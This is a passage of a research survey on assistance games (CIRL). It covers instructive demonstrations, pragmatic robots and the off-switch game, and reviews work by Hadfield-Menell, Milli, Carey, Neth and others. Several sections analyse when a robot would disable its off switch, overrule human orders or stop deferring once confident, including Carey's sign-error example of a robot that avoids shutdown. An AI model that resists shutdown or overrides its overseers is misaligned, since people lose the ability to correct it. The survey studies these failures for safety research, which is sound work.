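The reward function has no term for teaching or learning, but the game still gives the human a reason to teach and the robot a reason to learn. Suppose the owner of the robot vacuum cleaner spends one step carrying it to the kitchen. That step may earn no reward, but if the robot learns from it which room matters, it will spend its next fifty steps better, and those steps also count towards the owner's total. For the same reason, the robot gains by watching closely or trying something to see how the owner reacts.

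The set-up resembles what economists call the principal–agent problem, in which an employer has to design pay so that an employee with other interests does the job well. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a robot, unlike an employee, has no desires of its own, only the objective its designers give it. In AI, they argue, misalignment comes entirely from missing information, because designers who could write down the right reward function could program it in. This argument rests on the strong assumption that engineers can build a machine that reliably pursues the human's reward, whatever that turns out to be, and the game doesn't help if they can't. The model also assumes that people know what they want, which *Biased reward-learning in CIRL* disputes.

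### One planner in place of two

Games in which two actors share a reward but see different things, called decentralized POMDPs, are very hard to solve in general. Each actor collects private observations at every step, so a good plan has to allow for everything the other might have seen. General algorithms for these games take doubly exponential time. A CIRL game is easier because its only private fact is θ, which the human learns at the start and which never changes.

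To use this, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues imagine a coordinator who sees everything the two players both see, but not θ. At each step the coordinator gives the robot an action and the human a rule, such as "carry the robot to the kitchen if you care more about the kitchen, and otherwise wait". The human then follows the rule using their own θ. The problem now has a single decision-maker who is uncertain about one hidden fact, which makes it an ordinary POMDP.

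Each hidden state of this POMDP pairs a state of the world with a set of preferences, so there are |S| × |Θ| hidden states. For example, a flat with two rooms, each clean or dirty, and a robot that may be in either room has 8 world states. With two possible sets of preferences, the POMDP has 16 hidden states. That number stays the same however long the game lasts, whereas in the general problem the coordinator would also have to track each player's growing history. The robot therefore needs no memory beyond its current belief about θ. In at least one optimal pair of policies, the robot uses only the world state and that belief to choose its actions, and the human also uses θ.

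In the reviews that NIPS (2016) published with the paper, one referee thought the proof of this theorem was either wrong or unclear, and two others found the theoretical results straightforward or not especially deep. Later papers have built on the reduction, which suggests that the proof was unclear rather than wrong.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warned that the reduced problem might still be very challenging. A rule for the human has to name an action for every possible θ, so the number of possible rules increases very quickly as Θ grows.

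### Paperclips and staples

Robots often learn from a person first and work alone later. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model this as a game with a learning phase followed by a deployment phase. The robot learns nothing more about θ during deployment, so its best policy is to act as if θ equaled the average of its belief. The human's best policy in the learning phase is less obvious, and a small example shows that doing the task well is not always best.

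The human in the example needs office supplies. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ, where θ is between 0 and 1. The robot initially treats every value of θ as equally likely. The human goes first and can make two staples, one of each, or two paperclips. The robot then makes 90 staples, 50 of each, or 90 paperclips.

Suppose θ is 0.49, so the human slightly prefers staples. Two staples are worth 2 × 0.51 = 1.02 and one of each is worth 1, so an expert makes two staples. The robot concludes that the human prefers staples and makes 90 of them, worth 90 × 0.51 = 45.9. If the human had made one of each, giving up 0.02, the robot would have made 50 of each, worth 50, which is 4.1 more.

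The same comparison works for any θ. Making two staples leads to 92 staples altogether, worth 92(1 − θ). Making one of each leads to 51 of each, which is always worth 51. The two totals are equal when

51 = 92(1 − θ)

which gives θ = 41/92, or about 0.446. On the paperclip side the condition is 51 = 92θ, which gives θ = 51/92, or about 0.554. Anywhere between these values, the human does best to make one of each. An expert who ignores the robot would do so only if θ were exactly 0.5.

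The robot's response also makes sense. If it knows the human's policy and sees the human choose one of each, it can infer that θ lies between 41/92 and 51/92, with an average of 0.5. At that average, 50 of each is worth 50, while 90 of either item is worth only 45. Neither player can do better by changing only its own policy.

The example proves the theorem that in some games, a human facing a robot that runs IRL does better by *not* giving the expert demonstration that IRL expects. It does not prove that the difference is usually large. Here the interval covers about 11% of the possible values of θ, and teaching raises the total, averaged over all possible values of θ, from 69 to about 69.3.

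A NIPS referee asked whether the result arises only because the human and the robot have different abilities. In this example it does. If the robot, like the human, could make only two items, one of each would never be worth more than two of the better kind, so the robot could learn everything it needed from an expert's choice.

### Teaching a robot to navigate a grid

In an experiment in the same paper, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated a mobile robot on a grid and gave the human and the robot the same moves. The human steered for the first half of the time while the robot watched, and the robot drove alone for the second half. The reward at each square was a weighted sum of either 3 or 10 features, each centered on a point that both players knew. The researchers sampled 500 sets of weights at random. The robot always learned by Ziebart and colleagues' maximum entropy IRL, and the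 "human" was a program that followed one of two policies.

The expert policy headed for the best square and stayed there. This taught the robot where the maximum was, but little else. The instructive policy instead chose the path τ that maximized

φ(τ) · θ − η‖φ_θ − φ(τ)‖²

The first term is the reward along the path. In the second, φ(τ) is the path's total of each feature, and φ_θ is the total the robot would expect on average from someone with preferences θ. The penalty grows with the difference between them, and η sets how much reward the human will give up to be clear. In one illustrated example, the grid has two areas of high reward and the instructive path visits both. The researchers compare their method to Dragan and Srinivasa's legible motion, where the roles were reversed and the robot moved so that a person could guess its goal.

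They measured *regret*, the reward the robot lost by acting on its estimate of the weights instead of the true ones. With 3 features, regret was 11.3 after an expert demonstration and 0.2 after an instructive one. With 10 features, the figures were 16.1 and 4.3. The robot's estimate of the 10 weights was nearly as inaccurate after the instructive demonstration as after the expert one (a squared error of 13.3 against 15.3). The instructive demonstration seems to have taught the robot mainly what it needed to choose a route.

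Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also varied how close to perfect the robot expected the human to be, and found that an intermediate assumption gave the lowest regret. A robot that expects random moves learns nothing from the human's path, but the human has no way to show a robot that expects perfection which reward function is right, because many have the same best path. Allowing for some error therefore helps the robot even when the human is teaching carefully.

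The experiment had no human participants, and one NIPS referee wanted real experimental results before accepting that the method worked in practice. Another asked whether the outcome could be due to using a single demonstration. This doubt is reasonable because several expert paths from different starting squares would have shown the robot more of the map.

### A teacher who makes mistakes

The optimal pair of policies requires a perfectly rational human. A year later, ten Berkeley researchers, among them Fisac, Gates, Hadfield-Menell, Griffiths and Dragan, tried to use a more realistic model of the human in *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (2017). The paper starts from the problem of an infinite regress of beliefs. The robot has a belief about what the human wants, the human needs a belief about the robot's belief, the robot needs a belief about that, and so on. The reduction to a POMDP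 avoids this regress only if both players are rational and can coordinate before the game starts.

They borrowed a solution from psychological research on teaching, some of it by Griffiths. In their version, the human is noisily rational and chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(β × Q), where Q is the total reward the team can expect after that action, including from whatever the robot will do once it has updated its belief. This definition is circular, because an action's meaning depends on who would choose it, which depends on how the robot will interpret it. The method works backward from the end of the game and, for each step, finds a fixed point, meaning a set of choices and a set of interpretations that are consistent with each other.

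Fisac and colleagues call the human's behavior *pedagogic* because the human acts partly to inform the robot. They call the robot's behavior *pragmatic* because it interprets each action by inferring why the human chose it, as a listener does with a speaker's remark. Unlike a teacher in the psychological studies, the human is only trying to get the task done and informs the robot when that helps.

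The test domain, ChefWorld, is a simulated kitchen with spinach, tomatoes and bread. Soup needs puréed tomatoes, toast and no spinach, while salad needs chopped spinach, chopped tomatoes and toast. Only the robot can purée or toast. In one example, the human wants soup but the robot initially believes the goal is salad. On the second turn, the human waits. A pragmatic robot infers that someone who wanted salad would have added spinach, so it switches to soup. A robot that uses standard IRL sees the same human actions but doesn't make this inference, and it fails to make the soup.

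Fisac and colleagues then computed how often the team would make the right dish out of four possible recipes, for humans of different reliability.

| Human's reliability | Standard IRL | Assistance game |
|---|---|---|
| β = 1 | 24% | 29% |
| β = 2.5 | 38% | 70% |
| β = 5 | 46% | 97% |
| Perfectly rational | 71% | 100% |

Neither approach works well when the human is very erratic. With a more reliable human, the assistance game does far better, and with a fairly reliable one (β = 5) it does better than IRL does with a perfect one. But the table doesn't show how much of the gain comes from the robot, because the human's behavior differs too. The human ignores the robot's inferences in the IRL column and teaches in the assistance-game column. The simulated human also behaves exactly as the robot's model assumes. Fisac and colleagues wrote that value alignment was possible "not just in theory,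 but also in practice", but a simulated kitchen can't establish the second part.

### Solving larger games

These games were still tiny because the coordinator's options grow exponentially with the number of recipes. The coordinator chooses a rule that gives the human an action for each recipe, along with one action for the robot. With two ingredients, each player has three possible actions, counting doing nothing. If there are two recipes, there are 3² = 9 rules for the human, and pairing each with one of the robot's three actions gives 27 options. With six recipes there are 3⁶ × 3 = 2,187. In general there are |A_H|^|Θ| × |A_R| options, where |A_H| and |A_R| are the numbers of actions available to the human and the robot, and |Θ| is the number of recipes.

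Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found a way to avoid nearly all of them. The usual method of solving a POMDP works backward from the last step, using a formula called the Bellman update to calculate a plan's value at each step from what follows it. By the time the algorithm reaches a given step, it has already calculated how the robot will respond to each human action. Because the human knows θ and sees everything else, the algorithm can calculate what a person with each θ would do and discard every other rule. That leaves only the robot's own |A_R| actions to compare, three in the kitchen with two ingredients. The researchers proved that the shortcut still finds the optimal policy.

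The same change removes the need to assume that the human is perfectly rational. The update works with any rule that calculates how likely the human is to choose each option from the options' values, including the noisily rational model.

Malik and colleagues timed the method on a similar cooking game. With two ingredients and three recipes, the standard update took 395 seconds and theirs took 0.11, about 3,500 times faster. With four or more recipes, the standard method used up the computer's 16 gigabytes of memory, while the new one solved six recipes in about a third of a second. Approximate solvers improved too, and given 30,000 simulated samples, only the modified solver could handle games with six or seven ingredients. It also found a policy for a Mars rover that collects rock samples on a 5 × 5 grid, taking turns with a scientist who knows which rocks are valuable. Two rival methods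 ran out of memory there almost at once.

Larger games made it possible to study what a good solution involves. Suppose a sandwich needs two units of bread and one of meat, and soup needs one of bread, one of meat and two of tomatoes. The robot starts by preparing meat. In the optimal solution, a human who wants soup then prepares tomatoes, and a human who wants a sandwich does nothing. Waiting would be a poor choice for a cook working alone, but preparing bread could leave the robot unsure which dish the human wants, since both use it.

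In a game with four recipes, Malik and colleagues also varied separately how the human behaved and how the robot expected the human to behave, two influences that ChefWorld had combined. When the human taught, the team made the right dish 94% of the time with a rational human and 91% with a noisy one. When the human acted like a lone expert, those rates fell to 70% and 41%. Most of the benefit in this game came from having a human who teaches, whether or not the robot expected it. Averaged over all these humans, a robot that expected teaching succeeded about 77% of the time, compared with 76% for one that expected a perfectly rational expert.

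So it matters a good deal whether real people teach. In a pilot study, 12 participants, ten of whom reported a technical background, did on-screen cooking tasks with two robots. The experimenter told them which robot was a "student" that expected to be taught and which was an "observer". The student robot was clearly more successful with five recipes, but its advantage across all the tasks was not statistically significant (p = 0.08). Ten of the 12 preferred it, although the labels could have influenced their preference. Many participants said they had behaved much the same with both robots, and one described choosing ingredients to eliminate the wrong recipes as quickly as possible. This suggests that some people teach without working out an equilibrium, which is encouraging for the theory. Malik and colleagues called the study very preliminary.

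### Agreeing in advance

An optimal solution to the game specifies a policy for the human as well as the robot, but a person cannot be programmed to follow a policy. If a game has several equally good solutions, the human may follow one while the robot follows another.

Fisac and colleagues give an example with two buttons, one blue and one red, that a person can press to ask the robot for a blue or a red object. Pressing blue for a blue object seems natural, but the opposite convention works just as well if both sides expect it. The conventions in the cooking games are subtler because the human can signal by waiting. A human who waits wants soup in the ChefWorld example and a sandwich in Malik and colleagues' example. Each reading is correct in its own game, but a person in a real kitchen would have to guess which one the robot was using.

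Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had raised the problem themselves in a footnote, which left the case of several optimal pairs to future work. One NIPS referee asked for more discussion of it. In the final text, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues reply that finding the optimal pair is not the same as solving the game. The pair is the best that human and robot could do if they coordinated perfectly before the human learned θ, and the researchers call such coordination "clearly infeasible in reality". They still consider the reduction useful for designing algorithms and for justifying approximate ones, and they say that how two independent actors reach compatible policies is an important subject for research.

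They concede the objection in that reply, but it affects some of their results more than others. The theorem about expert demonstrations concerns a human who responds to a robot running ordinary IRL. The human has to understand how the robot learns, but the two don't need to agree on anything. The same is true of the grid experiment. The objection applies more strongly to the results from 2017 and 2018, because there the robot interprets an action correctly only if the human chose it with that interpretation in mind. The generalized Bellman update allows the human to make mistakes, but it still calculates the human's choices from the robot's plan, which a real person would have to foresee.

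People often settle on the same convention without discussing it, by choosing whatever stands out. Fisac and colleagues thought robots would need to account for this, but left it for later. Fisac, by then at Princeton, returned to the problem in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026), which presents a method that derives the convention from the task. Lazarski and Fisac note that planning with the 2017 solution is still too slow to do while a robot is working. Their method starts with a human who acts alone, then considers a robot that expects such a human, a human who anticipates that robot, and finally a robot that anticipates that human. They prove that stopping there gives an optimal solution for one class of games.

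Their example is a person and a robot who take turns stacking blocks into one of two shapes. At one point the shape the person wants requires a block at the side, while the other shape allows a block either at the side or on top. The person puts a block at the side. A robot that uses standard IRL raises its probability for the right shape from b to 2b/(1 + b), so if it starts at 0.25 it reaches only 0.4 and goes on to build the wrong one. A block on top would not have helped either. The pragmatic robot reasons that someone who wanted the other shape would have put the block on top, and concludes that the person wants the shape that requires the side block. This works because the two moves already have different uses. The same reasoning would not work in the example of the two buttons, since a person acting alone has no reason to press either.

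Another approach is to let the human and the assistant learn a convention by playing repeatedly. Researchers have built solvers that perform well on larger assistance games, but without a guarantee that the two will learn to play well together. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, including Russell, 2026) provides such a guarantee for a simplified game. In each round, the human sees a preference and acts, and the assistant sees the action and responds. Both then see the reward, which the robot in the 2016 game could not. Over many rounds, their average reward approaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of what the best pair of policies would have earned. Under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share.

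The two do not have to agree on anything beforehand, though sharing a codebook that links sequences of human actions to assistant policies speeds things up. Halving the guaranteed limit on the average shortfall takes about four times as many rounds with the codebook and roughly sixteen times as many without it. The assistant can use any of a broad family of learning algorithms, but the human has to follow a specific one, repeatedly computing a good joint plan from all past preferences and then carrying out the human's half of it. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues have therefore removed the need for prior agreement only for a person who can do that calculation.

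## The off-switch game and the question of obedience

In 2016 the four Berkeley researchers who developed the assistance game also used it to study whether a robot would let a person switch it off. Roboticists had previously had little reason to ask this. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues took the problem from Turing, Omohundro and the shutdown work of Soares and colleagues, but answered it with decision theory. A robot that is unsure what its user wants can treat the user's attempt to switch it off as evidence about what the user wants.

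### One decision each

The robot moves first and has three options. It can act at once without giving the human a say, for instance by disabling its off switch. It can switch itself off. Or it can propose the action and wait for the human to either let it go ahead or switch it off. The human knows the action's value to them, U, but the robot has only a probability for each possible value. Switching off is worth 0. As in any assistance game, both players get the same score.

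Let π(U) be the probability that the human allows an action worth U. The robot's incentive to defer is

Δ = E[π(U)U] − max(E[U], 0)

The first term is the expected value to the robot of waiting. The second is the expected value of its better alternative, either acting at once (E[U]) or switching itself off (0). If Δ is positive, waiting is the robot's best option.

A rational human allows the action if U is zero or more and stops it if U is negative. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that Δ is then never negative, so waiting is never worse than acting at once or switching off. If the action is good, the human allows it and the robot gets the same gain as if it had acted at once. If the action is bad, the human stops it and the robot gets 0, as it would by switching off. If the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad, waiting is strictly better on average than both alternatives.

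The proof holds however confident the robot is that the action is good, but it requires the human's choice to depend on U. If the robot models the human as someone who presses the switch with a fixed probability, whatever the action is worth, waiting is never better than the better alternative. Similarly, a robot would have no reason to preserve a switch that only lightning could press. At best the robot is indifferent, like the agent that Soares and colleagues designed.

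### What mistakes do to the incentive

Suppose an action is worth +10 with probability 0.7 and −20 with probability 0.3. Acting at once yields 7 − 6 = 1 on average. Deferring to a rational human yields 7, because the human stops the action whenever it would do harm. Δ is therefore 6.

Now suppose the human makes the wrong choice with a fixed probability ε, whether the action is good or bad. Deferring yields

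7(1 − ε) − 6ε = 7 − 13ε

This equals 1 when ε = 6/13, so deferring is worse than acting at once only if the human's error rate is above about 46%. The human only has to do slightly better than a coin flip. If the robot is more confident, with probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01, acting at once yields 9.7 and deferring yields 9.9 − 10.1ε. Deferring is then worse above an error rate of about 2%, and few people err less often than that. The bad outcome is as bad as before, and only the robot's belief has changed. If that belief is mistaken, the robot will ignore the person who could have corrected it.

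The fixed error rate simplifies the paper's model, in which the human is noisily rational and errs less often when more is at stake. The probability of allowing the action is 1/(1 + exp(−U/β)), and here a larger β means a *less* reliable human. With β = 10, the human in the first example would veto the good action 27% of the time but allow the bad one only 12% of the time, so deferring would yield about 4.4.

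Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also derived a formula for a robot whose belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ²:

Δ = σ²E[π′(U)] − |μ|Pr(C)

Here π′ is how fast the chance of approval rises as the action gets better, and C is the event that the human overrules what the robot would have done alone. The second term is what the robot would lose if the human overruled it at random. The first term grows with the robot's uncertainty and with how closely the human's choices follow U. In their example, an autonomous car takes an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car is nearly certain of what it should do, and the toddler can hardly judge its driving, so it would be irresponsible to show the child an off switch.

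Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, thought that the normal distribution and the noisily rational human were often unnatural assumptions. They showed that the robot's choice depends on only five numbers: the chance that the action is good, its average value if good and if bad, and the chance that the human chooses correctly in each case. This separates the effect of vetoing good actions from that of approving bad ones. The confident robot above would lose about 0.2 points on average from a 2% rate of wrong vetoes but only 0.004 from a 2% rate of wrong approvals, so it has most reason to bypass a cautious person.

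Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested one remedy, making the robot less sure of itself than the evidence warrants, in a simulation where it gets a noisy reading of each customer's preferences. The robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence. With more uncertainty it deferred more but achieved less, and the loss was greater when it had more actions to choose from. The researchers also concluded that an overconfident robot is hard to correct.

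### Better than obedient

In the off-switch game, the human can only approve or veto. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a human who orders an action at each step and a robot that decides whether to carry it out or do something else. The reward is a weighted sum of features, and only the human knows the weights. The human is noisily rational, so some orders are mistakes. Most of the paper assumes that the robot's action does not affect the next situation, so the robot never has to plan ahead.

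They compared an obedient robot with one that runs IRL on all the orders so far and does whatever is best under its estimate of the weights. The second robot's extra reward is its *autonomy advantage*. Suppose the owner of the robot vacuum cleaner values a clean kitchen one point more than a clean study but, through carelessness, orders the kitchen only 73% of the time. The obedient robot cleans the kitchen 73% of the time. After a few dozen orders, the other robot is almost sure that the owner prefers the kitchen. It then cleans the kitchen every time, disobeying 27% of its orders and earning 0.27 points more per trip on average.

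Milli and colleagues proved that the best robot acts on the mean of its belief about the weights, and that on average it never does worse than an obedient one. It obeys every order only if the human is perfectly rational. As it learns, it comes to follow only the orders that are actually best. A less reliable human gives the robot a larger eventual advantage over an obedient one, but also poorer evidence, so the robot takes longer to reach that advantage.

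These results assume that the robot's model is right, and Milli and colleagues thought any model of something as complex as human preferences would almost certainly be wrong. They examined two kinds of misspecification, starting with a robot that misjudges how reliable the human is. This error doesn't change the behavior of a robot that uses the weights under which the orders are most likely (the maximum likelihood estimate). If it overrates or underrates the human, it scales all the weights up or down together and still chooses the same action. The error does affect the theoretically best robot, which has to balance the orders against its prior belief. The simpler robot also obeys the first order it receives if any set of weights could justify it, while the best robot may not.

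A mistake about what the human cares about is worse. In simulations with ten possible actions, a robot that lacked some of the relevant features disobeyed too often and could do worse than an obedient one. For example, an owner might keep sending the vacuum cleaner away from the nursery because the baby is asleep. If noise is not among its features, the robot may treat these orders as mistakes. A robot with extra, irrelevant features was more obedient than necessary but eventually gained the full advantage of autonomy. Milli and colleagues warned that this advantage could easily turn into "rebellion regret", and advised designers to include too many features rather than too few.

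They also proposed a way to check whether the robot's model has the right features. The robot obeys its first few orders, ten in their simulation, whether or not it agrees with them. For each one, it works out whether it would have obeyed that order if it had been the first. A robot with the right features should find that it would have obeyed nearly all of them. If it finds that it would often have disobeyed, its model is probably missing something, and it keeps obeying permanently. In the simulation, a robot with this check did better than one without it when features were missing, and just as well when none were.

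This work had a more direct precedent in robotics than the off-switch game did. In assistive teleoperation, a person steers a robot with imperfect input, and the robot acts on its guess about what the person is trying to do. In 2012, Dragan and Srinivasa published a method that combines the person's input with the robot's prediction. Milli and colleagues noted that researchers in this area had assumed the robot should assist, whereas they had found cases in which it should just obey. They motivated the paper with both a coffee robot that ignores orders and potentially catastrophic threats to humanity, citing Bostrom on the latter. They advised aiming in the long run for robots that decide intelligently when to obey, and in the meantime building robots that err on the side of obedience.

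### A plus sign in place of a minus

A person most needs an off switch when the designers have made a mistake. In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) constructed an example with a simple programming error. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) supported the research.

The robot in the example chooses between a safe action, always worth 1, and a risky one worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The risky action is therefore worth either 2 or −50. The robot does not know θ but can learn about it from the human's orders. There is also a 10% chance that the programmer got a sign wrong, so that the robot calculates 2 + 52θ. The risky action then appears to be worth 2 or 54, so the robot always chooses it, whatever the human orders. In 5% of cases the sign is wrong and θ is 1, so the human loses 50. Averaged over all cases, that is a loss of 2.5. The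 other 95% of cases are worth at most 2 each, which adds at most 1.9 to the average, so the human expects to lose overall.

Adding an instruction to shut down does not help, because the faulty robot treats it as more evidence about θ. Carey then tried forcing the robot to obey that instruction, which worked and raised the human's expected result to 0.9. But the robot avoided the point at which the button worked if it could. A reward for shutting down made correctly programmed robots shut down too. A version of the indifference approach worked if the robot lost something by avoiding the button, but failed if it gained even slightly, for example by putting the button's hardware to another use.

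The check that Milli and colleagues proposed has a similar weakness. Carey imagined a robot that cannot tell a good action from a bad one and always carries out the bad version. When the human orders the good action, the order appears to match the robot's prediction perfectly. The robot passes the check, stops deferring and does the wrong thing from then on, so it never shuts down if shutting down is the good action.

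None of this contradicts the theorems, which assume that the robot's beliefs about the reward are properly set up. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had already seen this gap and left the effects of a wrong model to future work. Critch, the center's first research scientist, and Krueger conceded Carey's point in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), writing that a system may still resist correction if its uncertainty about the reward is not appropriately specified. This is a large concession. Researchers made the robot uncertain because designers cannot write down the right reward, but designers now have to write down a suitable range of rewards and a probability for each.

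Carey's conclusion was milder than the title suggests. Carey wanted a small, simple shutdown module that engineers could verify separately, attached to a system that would have no incentive to remove it even if much of the system's other code was wrong. To Carey, it seemed quite feasible to describe such a system within the assistance-game framework. Six years later, in *Human Control* (2023), Carey and Tom Everitt reviewed the proposals and found that no algorithm yet gave a system an incentive to accept correction across a range of plausible toy examples.

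### A robot with nothing left to learn

The two numerical examples above could describe the same robot before and after it has studied its user. As its confidence rises from 70% to 99%, its incentive to defer falls from 6 points to 0.2. Researchers at MIRI, including Eliezer Yudkowsky, turned this into a general objection called the problem of fully updated deference. They argued that uncertainty gives a robot a reason to defer only while it still has something to learn from the person, and that a capable robot might learn it another way.

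Astral Codex Ten's 2022 blog post *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* illustrates the objection with a badly designed AI that wants to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favorite color. It thinks the color is blue but isn't sure. When people try to switch it off, its uncertainty seems to give it a reason to let them, since they know their favorite color. But it can also ask them the color. Once they answer "red", it has no further reason to defer, and it makes red paperclips.

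Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had noticed the problem themselves, and called it an important limitation that the robot could learn about the objective only from the human's decision. They wrote that a robot with other sources of information might disable its switch, learn what it needed and then decide. In the first example above, deferring to a human who errs 10% of the time yields 5.7 points. If the robot could find out for itself whether the action was good, it would get 7, so it would prefer to do that as long as finding out lowered its score by less than 1.3 points. *The Veto Variable* (2026) makes the same point, that deference in the game depends on what other sources of information the robot has as well as on how well calibrated it is.

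People lose little when the robot stops deferring if it has learned exactly what they want, but if it has settled permanently on something wrong, they can no longer rely on the off switch. Russell and Yudkowsky argued about this risk in replies published by Astral Codex Ten. Russell compared designing a robot that learns human values to writing an algorithm for square roots, which is far easier than guessing the square root of a trillion-digit number. Yudkowsky agreed that a correct rule for learning values would be much simpler than the values themselves. But he replied that if the designers get the rule wrong, the robot will still pursue whatever the rule leads it to, and it won't accept shutdown just because it learned from people.

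Russell also maintained that the AI would let people switch it off, and described it as starting from a weak prior and gradually converging. That is a good reply while the robot still has a lot to learn from people, but it doesn't help if the robot has converged on the wrong answer, which is the case Yudkowsky had in mind. The theorem can't settle the matter because the game ends after one decision.

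They also disagreed about whether anyone could build such a robot. Developers train modern systems by gradient descent, gradually adjusting them towards behavior that scores well, and Astral Codex Ten argued that this process had no natural place for making a system uncertain about its objective. Russell answered that this applied only to systems based on deep learning, and that programs such as AlphaZero, which plays board games, still relied on old-fashioned search. Yudkowsky agreed that engineers could give a system a simple goal in an artificial world like a board game, but said they could not give it a goal about real objects beyond its sensors.

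### A human who might not mean it

The philosopher Sven Neth (2025) connected the worry about priors to ordinary communication in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*. He adapted an example of Russell's in which an assistant called Rob considers booking an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the booking is worth somewhere between −10 and 90 to Alice, with every value equally likely. Booking without asking is worth 40 on average, while asking is worth 40.5 because Alice will refuse in the 10% of cases where the booking would be a mistake. But Rob may mishear Alice, or Alice may be lying, perhaps even to herself. If the chance of a misleading answer is more than about 1.2%, Rob does better to book without asking.

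Neth explained that Rob has a reason not to defer, even though the information is free, because deferring also means doing what Alice says. If the chance of a misleading answer is 2%, deferring is worth slightly less than 40. Listening to Alice and then deciding is worth exactly 40, because Rob would book regardless of her answer. The link that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues drew between deferring and the value of information holds only if Rob can fully trust the answer.

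One reply is that Rob *should* overrule an unreliable Alice, much as Milli and colleagues recommend. Neth accepted this if Rob's prior is reasonable. With a strange prior, the same reasoning could lead Rob to ignore a sensible refusal, so the designers again have to get the prior right. Neth also pointed out that an AI might not value information. Some theories of rational choice that give extra weight to the worst case recommend avoiding evidence that could mislead. An AI that is unsure it will update its beliefs correctly can also have reason to turn down free evidence.

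Neth allowed that an AI might still defer nearly always, but thought this was not enough when one exception could be irreversible. The example doesn't show that exceptions would be common at high stakes. Rob gains little by asking because the worst hotel booking is only slightly bad. If the worst outcome were a catastrophe, and Rob gave it even a modest probability, asking would be worth much more. The main danger is a robot that gives the catastrophe almost no probability, which brings back Carey's objection.

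### Learning from preferences first

In the original game, the robot starts with a belief about U. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) added a stage in which the robot forms that belief. The human first sends the robot a set of comparisons, such as which of two amounts of butter makes a better risotto. The robot estimates the human's tastes from these and then decides whether to try a new recipe, keep the old one or ask.

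Benavoli and colleagues modeled human error in two ways, as random noise and as an inability to tell similar options apart. In both models, a robot will defer to an error-prone person only if it is uncertain about what the person wants. In 1,000 simulations with 30 noisy comparisons each, a robot that kept only its best estimate, as an ordinary neural network would, never deferred. Robots that also tracked their uncertainty sometimes did, even when they calculated it only roughly.

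They concluded that AI systems which ignore uncertainty risk disabling their own off switches. This conclusion goes further than the simulation, in which the robot only chose not to ask about a recipe. The original game also treats acting without permission and disabling the switch as one option, but in practice they are very different. For example, a program that books a hotel without asking can still be turned off.

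Benavoli and colleagues also considered the case where the robot loses points by communicating with the human. A robot with no uncertainty then never defers, even to a perfectly rational human, because it would lose points to get an answer it already has. An uncertain robot defers only if the answer is worth more than the points it loses. In the first numerical example it would give up as many as 6 points to ask a perfectly rational person, and in the second only 0.2.

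### When the robot knows things the human does not

The original game assumes that the human knows everything the robot knows. A more capable AI would probably have more sensors and think faster, so this assumption is weakest in the cases that concern safety researchers most. Garber, Subramani and colleagues at the center, including Russell, dropped the assumption in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024). They found that a robot may then do best to act without asking, even if the human is perfectly rational and wants exactly what the robot wants.

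In their example, a person wants an assistant to delete some files. The person knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the assistant knows whether the code it has obtained is legacy code, written for 1.0, or modern code, written for 2.0. All four combinations are equally likely. Running the code has these payoffs, and not running it is worth 0:

| Operating system | Legacy code | Modern code |
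|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the person must decide based only on the operating system version. Running the code has an average payoff of −1 on version 1.0, so the person refuses, and +2 on version 2.0, so the person agrees. The overall average is 1. The pair can do better if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. The person then knows that any question is about modern code and again agrees only on version 2.0, which raises the average payoff to 1.75.

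Garber and colleagues proved that the assistant can always defer without loss if the person knows everything it knows, and never needs to defer if it knows everything the person knows. Between these extremes, giving the person more information can make the assistant ask less. In one variant, the assistant always asks when the person sees only the first digit of the version number. When the person sees the full number, the best plan is for the assistant to ask about one type of code and run the other without asking, which raises the average payoff from 1 to 1.33. Letting the assistant send a short message before it acts can also make it defer less, but if it can report everything it has seen, it can always defer without loss.

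These plans require the person and the assistant to agree on what a question means, which was also a difficulty with the cooking games. Garber and colleagues therefore considered a person who infers nothing from the assistant's decision to ask. Even then, giving the person more information could make the assistant defer less.

In these examples, the person gets a higher payoff when the AI acts alone, so it isn't obvious that anything has gone wrong. Garber and colleagues replied that a single payoff function may leave out part of what people want, in which case an AI that avoids shutdown to maximize it could still be a concern. They did not know how often such situations arise in practice.

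Some recent work seeks agents that accept shutdown, but not only because they are uncertain about their objective. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) gives an impossibility result for agents that only maximize expected reward under their beliefs. The result applies to a setting where shutdown brings no reward, the agent can rewrite its own reward, and the reward function wrongly favors some catastrophes. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) combines uncertainty with incomplete preferences, meaning that the agent does not rank every pair of outcomes. The philosopher Elliott Thornley has proposed an agent with no preference between running for a shorter and a longer time. Such an agent would not need to be uncertain about its objective, as *The Veto Variable* points out.

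## Treating a written reward function as evidence of what the designer meant

In the off-switch game, the robot starts out unsure what its user wants. In practice, a designer usually writes a single reward function, and the robot treats it as final. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposed that the robot instead treat the function as evidence and infer what the designer probably wanted, given that they wrote it with certain situations in mind.

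### A limited agent and a limited designer

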